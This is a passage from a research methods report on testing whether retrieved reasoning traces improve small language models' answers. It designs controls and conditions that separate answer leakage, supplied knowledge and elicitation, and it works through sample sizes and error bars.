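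Repeated sampling can also miss knowledge that a model has. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model's internal workings reliably identify the right answer, but the model is very unlikely to produce it even once in many attempts. So if the right answer never appears when the model is sampled without the trace, that is weak evidence that the trace supplied the knowledge.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that this problem is common. They asked three models simple factual questions up to 100 times each, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning cannot add facts to a model's parameters, so any gain on such questions should be elicitation. Yet the gap in pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in k attempts, often widened as k grew, so the repeated-sampling test would have misclassified this elicitation as new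 knowledge. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k in some cases.

### Cues that help a model recall

Gekhman and colleagues then looked for the reason in Gemini-2.5-Flash and found that part of the gain did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, single-attempt accuracy was higher than with no reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra length probably gave the model more computation. On the first set, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Rows of dots had brought no such benefit in Wei and colleagues' 2022 experiments, perhaps because those models had not been trained to reason.

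The rest of the gain came from related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts in the model's reasoning, removed those that linked the answer to the question, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal on its own, but could after reading a list of other facts from its reasoning, including the first nine kings. Such lists helped considerably more than meaningless text of the same length, even after a stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer. Since the model had produced all these facts itself, the gain came from eliciting its existing ability.

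The filter was also stricter than KRUX's. It removed statements that revealed either the correct answer or the model's own answer, which may be different. Applied to the Morpholino list, it should have removed the fact about R-loops.

This seems to conflict with KRUX, where facts from a model's own trace did not help. The difference is probably mostly due to the baselines. Gekhman and colleagues compared giving a model the facts with a baseline that had no reasoning. In the KRUX baseline, Qwen and Llama had apparently already written out their reasoning, so the list repeated what they had just recalled. Small models may also recall false facts more often. Even for Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning that contained a false fact led to the right answer 26.4% of the time on one set, compared with 41.4% when all the facts were correct.

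Adding a few words to the prompt can also improve recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of models that already reason by default. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA (trivia questions), Natural Questions and MATH.

| Model and prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
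|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, no reasoning | 11.8 | 6.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 12.7 | 7.4 | 64.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reasoning and cue | 12.8 | 7.6 | 64.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, no reasoning | 41.4 | 23.1 | 71.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, reasoning | 55.1 | 28.0 | 85.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, reasoning and cue | 56.1 | 28.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | 45.2 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
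| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning | 60.1 | 30.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning and cue | 61.2 | 32.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 90.8 | 57.0 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and cue | 91.5 | 58.1 | 91.6 |

The cue improved recall in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 points on average. Ma and Hewitt write that it does not help in mathematics. This holds for three of the models, but GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points there, slightly more than it gained on facts. Ma and Hewitt suggest that models already reason well in mathematics because their training rewarded it, but had not been trained to search their own knowledge. When the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to do so, its TriviaQA score rose by 9.9 points, so a short cue achieves only a small part of what elicitation can.

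These gains depend heavily on how much the model has stored. Reasoning raised Olmo-3-7B-Think's TriviaQA score by 13.7 points, but R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's by only 0.9. The smallest model presumably had few relevant facts to recall, which fits the results for Gemma 3. If traces greatly improve a reader with 1 or 2 billion parameters on factual questions, the gain is therefore more likely to come mostly from supplied knowledge or leaked answers than from elicitation. In a reader with 7 billion parameters, elicitation could account for a gain as large as those in KRUX.

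## An experimental design that separates the explanations

No published study of trace retrieval has run enough conditions to separate five possible explanations for better scores: leaked answers, corpus overlap, tidier replies, supplied knowledge and elicited ability. A single experiment could separate them, mostly with existing techniques. The design below assumes that a model writes multiple-choice questions from a collection of papers, as in the Argonne study, and that the reader model is small enough to run many times.

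### Preparing the questions and traces

1. Remove duplicate documents, including preprints of published papers. Assign each remaining document at random to a library, a development set or a test set.
2. Write questions from the documents in all three sets. For the test set, write only one question per document if there are enough documents.
3. Have the writer model answer every question. Put only the library's traces in the search index. Store the traces on test questions separately, to serve as own-question traces.
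4. Use the development questions to choose the trace format, the number of retrieved traces, the prompt, the token limit and the rule for extracting answers. Then freeze these choices.
5. Delete the answers from the traces and test what remains with a question-blind guesser. Publish the result and the exact prompts.
6. Run every condition on every test question. For each reply, log the retrieved texts, their source documents, the full prompt as the model received it, the reply and the extracted answer.

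Researchers have to split the source documents before anyone writes a question. If they split the questions instead, two questions about the same passage can land on opposite sides, and the trace for one may state the answer to the other. If they use an existing collection that they cannot split, the search program should exclude the tested question's own trace and all others from the same passage, or preferably the same document. Two papers can still report the same fact, so the design also needs an n-gram filter and a person to read the closest pairs. Researchers should report results with and without the suspicious questions.

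Development questions must not count towards the final score. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, audited ways of helping models answer questions about long videos. One method beat the baseline by 6.5 percentage points on the 200 questions used for development, but by only 1.7 on the full set of 900. Lin also found that speech transcripts lowered accuracy on one test by 10.0 points when they came after the question, but did not lower it when they came before. The position of the trace is therefore one of the choices that should be fixed in advance and kept the same in all conditions.

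Researchers should spend similar effort on the prompt for each condition, or the condition they favour will win partly because they made more attempts at its prompt. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends recording every change to a protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

Logs matter because software can fail without warning. Some of Lin's early "transcript" conditions contained no transcript, so a 4.7-point gain that seemed to come partly from added text needed another explanation. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found similar faults in *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests whether folders of instructions, called skills, help coding agents. Four tasks had only placeholder folders, and one agent program added 48 skills of its own in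 155 of the 184 runs that Zhang and Long checked. Three faults in how tasks were graded or defined accounted for 17% of the total gain. Without the affected results, the average gain fell from 17.6 to 15.3 points.

### The conditions

Each reader model answers every test question under nine conditions. The last two columns show which score to subtract and what the difference isolates.

| Condition | Text added to the question | Subtract | What the difference isolates |
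|---|---|---|---|
| No context | None | – | – |
| Irrelevant trace | Library traces on unrelated problems | No context | Length and layout |
| Reader's own trace | The reader's earlier reasoning, without its answer | No context | A second attempt with no outside knowledge |
| Chunks | Nearest passages from library documents | Irrelevant trace | Relevant text of the ordinary kind |
| Other-question traces | Nearest library traces | Chunks | The advantage of reasoning over documents |
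| Facts only | General facts from the own-question trace | Irrelevant trace | Facts, plus any hint in their selection |
| Own-question trace | The writer's stripped trace on the test question | Facts only | Steps specific to the question, plus any leaked answer |
| Wrong own-question trace | A trace that argues for a wrong option | No context | How often the reader follows the trace |
| Bare answer | The writer's answer, without reasoning | Own-question trace | How far the trace falls short of the ceiling for copying |

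The other-question score minus the irrelevant-trace score is the total value of retrieving relevant traces. The own-question score minus the other-question score is the value of having a stronger model work on the test question itself.

All added texts should have the same number of tokens. A list of facts is shorter than a trace, so part of an irrelevant trace can pad it, and the bare answer can follow a whole irrelevant trace. All traces should refer to options by their content instead of their letters, because "C is wrong" in an irrelevant trace would steer the small model away from option C even when C is correct.

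**The irrelevant trace** needs to be readable text in the same layout as the others. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) used irrelevant instructions about arranging a shared office-supply station that copied the structure of the real ones and came within 1% of their length. Whitespace is a poor substitute. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of readable neutral filler and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of whitespace. A whitespace control would have overstated the value of a trace's content by more than 20 points.

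This control can also explain losses. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet lost 4.2 points when its prompt included a skill and 3.3 points when it included an irrelevant text of the same length. For GPT-5.1, the added length was almost harmless, and the skill's content caused the loss.

**The reader's own trace** tests whether written reasoning helps even when it contains nothing from a stronger model. *Trace as State* (2026) describes a version of this test in which large models received five of their own earlier traces, either before or after the source material. A small reader should probably get one short trace, because in *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), small models gained less from their own hints when the hints were longer, and the long ones often contained repetition and invented content.

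When chunks are compared with traces written for other questions, the chunks should come from the library, so that neither index contains text tied to the test question. Traces written for the test question itself should instead be compared with the passage from which the model wrote that question.

**Facts only** follows KRUX, but before the main test the researchers also ask the reader directly for each key fact. They can then compare the gain on questions where the reader could state the facts with the gain on questions where it could not. If the reader already knew the facts, a gain could also come from a hint in which facts were selected.

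**Wrong own-question traces** should each end in a wrong option chosen at random, so that they don't all lead to the mistake the reader would have made anyway. A second model or a person has to check that each trace is coherent and reaches the chosen option. The earlier formula for wrong traces then gives the share of questions on which the reader follows the trace.

**The bare answer** condition shows how readily the reader copies. A reader that always copied would get the same score as the writer, so the results should include the writer's score too. If a reader with own-question traces scores higher than the writer, it must be correcting some of the writer's mistakes, which copying cannot explain.

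A search program may fail to find the best trace in the library. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) handles this by comparing skills that a person selected with skills that the agent's software found. An expert could likewise pick library traces for 50 or 100 test questions. If the expert's choices help and the program's do not, the search is at fault, and the traces may still be useful.

### Changing the test questions

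Changing the question or its options while keeping the trace fixed can show what the small model takes from the trace.

Reordering the options is the easiest change. It should not affect the score if the traces mention no option letters, so a drop suggests that at least one trace still does.

Replacing the wrong options tests whether the reader works by elimination. The earlier iodine-131 trace rules out 133, 200, 267, 400 and 776 MBq. If the new wrong options are 25, 80, 120, 160, 320 and 600 MBq, ruling those earlier values out doesn't help, but the calculation still leads to 100 MBq. Writing the right option as 0.1 gigabecquerels also prevents the reader from finding it by matching text.

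The most informative change alters a quantity so that a different option becomes correct. If the question asks for the activity after 16 days instead of 24, the right answer becomes 200 MBq (option D), but the trace still ends at 100 MBq (option B). A small model that copies the trace's result will pick B, while one that has learned the method will halve the initial activity twice and pick D.

The no-context condition also has to use the altered questions, because a lower score on them need not come from the trace. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) notes that models do worse on mathematics problems when only the names or numbers change. For questions without quantities, the researchers can sometimes change what the question asks, for example by asking which structure does not take part in a process instead of which one does.

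A free-response version removes the answer options, so the model can't guess among them or eliminate wrong ones. It needs a grader, usually another language model, and NAAIMES advises checking automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. This version has to leave out questions that make no sense without options, so the multiple-choice score used for comparison should cover only the remaining questions.

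### Sample size and error bars

Since every condition uses the same questions, the analysis should compare answers question by question. If the traces turn f wrong answers into right ones and b right answers into wrong ones, the gain over N questions is (f − b) / N. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split between f and b at least that uneven if each changed answer were equally likely to go either way. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which one method fixes 8 of 20 answers and breaks 1. The gain is 35 percentage points, and the probability is 3.9%.

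The number of questions needed depends mostly on how many answers change. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the standard formula. For a true gain δ and a share d of questions whose outcome changes, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If 20% of outcomes change, detecting a gain of 5 points takes

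7.84 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 620 questions.

The smallest gain the test would detect this reliably is about 7 points with the 335 questions of the ASTRO exam, and about 9 points with only the 189 non-mathematical ones.

Small models may need more questions than that, because added text changes many of their answers. TinyLlama's rise from 17.6% to 71.0% means at least 53% of outcomes changed. Pandey found that retrieved passages overturned 42% to 64% of the answers that small models had previously got right. If 40% of outcomes change, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,250 questions. The development set can be used to estimate this share before the main test.

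Ready-made calculators can underestimate how many questions a test needs. Kotawala compared five tools and formulas on a case that needs 1,028 questions. For three of them, applying a common adjustment for paired data to the output gave 515.

Questions from the same document are not independent, because a reader that lacks one fact may get all of them wrong. With m questions per document and a correlation of r between their gains, the required number of questions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. Four questions per document and a correlation of 0.1 would raise it from 620 to about 810. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for such groups made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. Writing one question per document avoids the problem, and a collection the size of Argonne's has more than enough documents. Otherwise, the analysis should calculate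 confidence intervals by resampling whole documents.

With a fixed exam, researchers can still gain precision by averaging several replies per question. In Miller's 198-question example, going from one reply per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the variation between replies directly and found that it usually exceeded the variation between questions in paired comparisons. If the reader answers without writing out its reasoning, Miller recommends scoring the probability it assigns to the right option, which removes the variation between replies. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random replies are, just to reduce noise, because this can change the score itself.

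However, collecting more replies cannot make an exam more representative. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Someone who plans to use trace retrieval in a hospital needs an estimate of the second, which has larger error bars.

Some conclusions depend on two conditions scoring about the same, such as the conclusion that an irrelevant trace has no effect. A non-significant difference is not enough to show this, because a small test can miss real effects. The researchers should choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points either way, and check that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number of questions needed, which comes to about 495 if 20% of outcomes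 change between conditions. But if the true difference is zero, as the formula assumes, 495 questions give only a 60% chance of meeting this test, not the stated 80%, because the interval must stay within both ends of the margin. Reaching 80% takes about 685 questions.

Each added comparison makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. Applying the strictest correction to four main comparisons, all named in advance, raises the number of questions needed from 620 to about 880. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free program that takes a table with one row per answer and runs paired tests, resampling by group and corrections for multiple comparisons.

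Two easy checks can reveal faults in the set-up. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method with one comparison that has no real difference and others that have a known effect. Here, two runs of the no-context condition should show no difference, and giving the reader the bare answer should produce a large gain if the writer is much better than the reader.

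### A worked example with invented numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. A reader model with 3 billion parameters answers 800 questions, one per document, with seven options each. The writer model gets 90% of the questions right.

| Condition | Right answers | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 320 | 40 |
| Irrelevant trace | 336 | 42 |
| Reader's own trace | 344 | 43 |
| Chunks | 384 | 48 |
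| Other-question traces | 424 | 53 |
| Facts only | 496 | 62 |
| Own-question trace | 624 | 78 |
| Bare answer | 688 | 86 |
| Wrong own-question trace | 128 | 16 |

Layout explains little, because adding an irrelevant trace corrected 66 wrong answers but made 50 correct answers wrong. The net gain was 2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.2, which is within the 5-point margin.

The own-question trace beats the irrelevant one by 36 points, but much of that could be leakage. A guesser that can't see the question picks the writer's answer 18% of the time from the options alone and 68% of the time with the trace. By the earlier formula, 61% of the traces reveal the answer ((0.68 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18)). If the reader always adopted those answers, it would gain 0.61 × (90 − 42) = 29 points. The reader picks the planted option 64% of the time with wrong traces and 10% of the time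 without them, so by the same formula it follows the trace on 60% of the questions.

The altered questions confirm this for calculations, where the reader copied results from the traces and showed no sign of having learned the method. The researchers changed the quantities in 200 questions and reused the original traces. Adding the traces lowered the reader's accuracy on the altered questions from 34% to 22% and raised the share on which it picked the old answer from 11% to 47%.

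Traces from other questions give a smaller but more useful gain. They corrected 100 answers that were wrong with chunks and made 60 right answers wrong, a gain of 5.0 points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.1). The gain was still 4.6 points after the researchers removed 30 questions that resembled something in the library, so overlap with the library is not the main cause.

When asked directly, the reader could state the key facts for 240 of the 800 questions. On these, it made 80 errors with the irrelevant trace and 76 with other-question traces, a 5% reduction. On the other 560 questions, errors fell from 384 to 300, a 22% reduction. The larger reduction where the reader didn't know the facts suggests that the traces help by supplying knowledge.

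The researchers could conclude that retrieved traces help this reader with new questions, mainly by supplying facts, and help somewhat more than passages from papers do. They could not cite the 78% as evidence that the reader can reason from a trace.

### Which results support which explanation

The table lists the pattern of results that would most clearly support each explanation. Real results will rarely match one pattern exactly, and several explanations can hold at once.

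| Pattern of results | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The irrelevant trace helps almost as much as the relevant ones, and fewer replies lack a readable answer | Tidier replies |
| The own-question trace scores close to the bare answer, the question-blind guesser does well, and other-question traces add little | Answer leakage |
| The reader often picks planted options, and keeps the old answer when the quantities change | Copying the trace's conclusion |
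| The gain disappears when the wrong options change, or in the free-response version | Elimination of options |
| Other-question traces help only on questions with a close match in the library | Corpus overlap |
| Facts alone give most of the gain, mainly where the reader could not state them | Knowledge supply |
| The reader's own trace gives much of the gain, or traces help where the reader already knew the facts and the method | Elicitation |
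| Other-question traces beat both chunks and lists of facts from the same traces, and the reader solves altered questions with the new numbers | Use of a method |
| Chunks score below no context, and the logs show prompts cut short | Overflow of the context window |

Use of a method can be either supply or elicitation, and asking the reader directly about the method helps to decide between them.

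### Code-Guided Reasoning and other protocols

The closest published protocol for assisted small models comes from *Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models* (Biswas, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which a stronger model writes a short Python program for each multiple-choice question. The program sends the small model a series of prompts, compares its answers and returns one option. Because the program is written for the test question itself, it raises the same concerns as a reasoning trace for that question.

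The protocol's best feature is that it scores three answers separately: the small model's direct answer, its assisted answer, and the answer the stronger model recorded in the program. The program does not pass the recorded answer to the small model. The study covers six small models, nine datasets and 20,498 results.

| Results included | Direct (%) | Assisted (%) | Stronger model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
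| All questions | 23.3 | 62.4 | 79.2 |
| Average over pairs of model and dataset with any correct direct answers | 38.1 | 66.2 | 81.6 |
| Average over pairs with no correct direct answers | 0.0 | 62.2 | 82.3 |

The main result, in the middle row, is a gain of 28.1 points. But some of the direct scores behind it are far too low to reflect the models' ability. Llama 3.2 11B scored 1.2% on MedQA without help, well below chance, and 84.6% with it. When Biswas and colleagues kept only the pairs with direct scores above 30%, the gain was 14.1 points, which is probably closer to the real benefit.

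The three answers also allow a test for copying that Biswas and colleagues did not report. The stronger model was wrong on about 4,270 questions. According to the published overlap counts, the small model's assisted answer was right on only 249 of these (6%) and matched the stronger model's wrong answer on about 2,930 (69%). Some of these questions may have attractive wrong options or errors in the answer key. Even so, the small models seem mostly to have given the answer the program led to.

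Biswas and colleagues looked for leaks by searching the programs for hard-coded answers, which the instructions had forbidden. They found such patterns in 43 of 3,569 programs, and removing the affected results left the gain unchanged. This search would miss a program whose prompts merely steer the small model towards an option.

The paper lists three missing controls: a majority vote over repeated direct attempts, a direct prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a version that made repeated calls without code. The assisted condition used 7.4 times as many tokens as the direct one, so the majority vote might have closed part of the gap. The programs also sometimes lowered scores. On Time-MQA, a set of questions about data that change over time, the three models with the highest direct scores all dropped, by 1.2 to 5.4 points.

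Among studies that retrieve traces written for other questions, the one by Arabzadeh and colleagues is closest to the design above. But they retrieved three texts per question regardless of length, and raw chunks were 512 tokens while rewritten traces could be up to 2,048, so their comparisons don't separate the effect of content from the effect of length.

Lin's audit shows how much a well-chosen control can change a conclusion. Switching to a model that could process sound raised accuracy on questions about music videos by 15.1 points. With the soundtrack silenced, the same model kept 92% of that gain, so most of the improvement came from the change of model, not the soundtrack. The irrelevant trace is the equivalent control in trace retrieval.

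### Measuring what each retrieved text contributes

The conditions show whether traces help on average, but not which of the three or five retrieved traces helped. Several measures try to score individual texts, and *Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier ones. eRAG gives the reader model one text at a time and scores the resulting answer. UDCG combines a judgement of the text's relevance with the probability that the reader model answers at all when it sees only that text.

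Both miss texts that help only in combination. Saleminezhad and colleagues therefore give the reader all the texts at once, ask it to cite them in its reasoning, and score each text by those citations. They tested this on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and five question sets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the citation score had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with whether the answer was right, compared with 0.45 for UDCG.

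That advantage may arise partly because the citation score drops when the reader declines to answer, and a reply without an answer will usually count as wrong. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if the citations were uninformative. The model may also have reached its answer without using what it cited. A trace that leaks the answer would score highly on all of these measures.

Removing one trace at a time is a more direct test. If T is the set of retrieved traces and a the right answer, the contribution of trace t is

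log p(a | question, T) − log p(a | question, T without t).

A large positive value means the reader was less confident in the right answer without that trace. Measuring this takes one extra run per trace and requires the model's probabilities, which open small models provide. An irrelevant trace of the same length should replace the one removed. The measure does not distinguish a fact from a leaked answer either, but it identifies the traces most worth reading by hand, and a person can often see the difference immediately.

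### What to drop on a small budget

Each reader will generate 28,800 replies if it answers 800 questions four times in each of nine conditions, which is fairly cheap for a model with 3 billion parameters. The stronger model's traces and the human checks will probably cost more, so any budget cuts should start with those.

| What to drop | What is lost |
|---|---|
| Wrong own-question traces, which need the most checking | The rate at which the reader follows a trace; altered quantities still show it for calculations |
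| Facts only and the direct questions about facts | The distinction between knowledge supply and elicitation |
| Reader's own trace | A test of whether the reader could get the same gain from its own reasoning |
| Free-response version | A check on elimination and lucky guesses |
| Bare answer | The reader's willingness to copy; the writer's score still gives the upper limit |
| Chunks | Any claim that traces are better than ordinary retrieval |

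If the only question is whether to build a trace collection, four conditions are enough: no context, irrelevant traces, chunks and other-question traces. This design needs no traces on the test questions. A study of own-question traces needs to compare at least no context, an irrelevant trace, the own-question trace and the question-blind guesser. It should also include altered quantities wherever the questions allow them.

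Cutting the number of questions is a worse way to save. Going from 620 questions to 310 raises the smallest gain the test can reliably detect from 5 to about 7 points, which is more than the advantage of traces over chunks for most of the Argonne reader models. A smaller set can also get the direction of a small effect wrong. When Lin drew random sets of 200 questions from the full 900, 35.8% of them reversed the sign of the effect.
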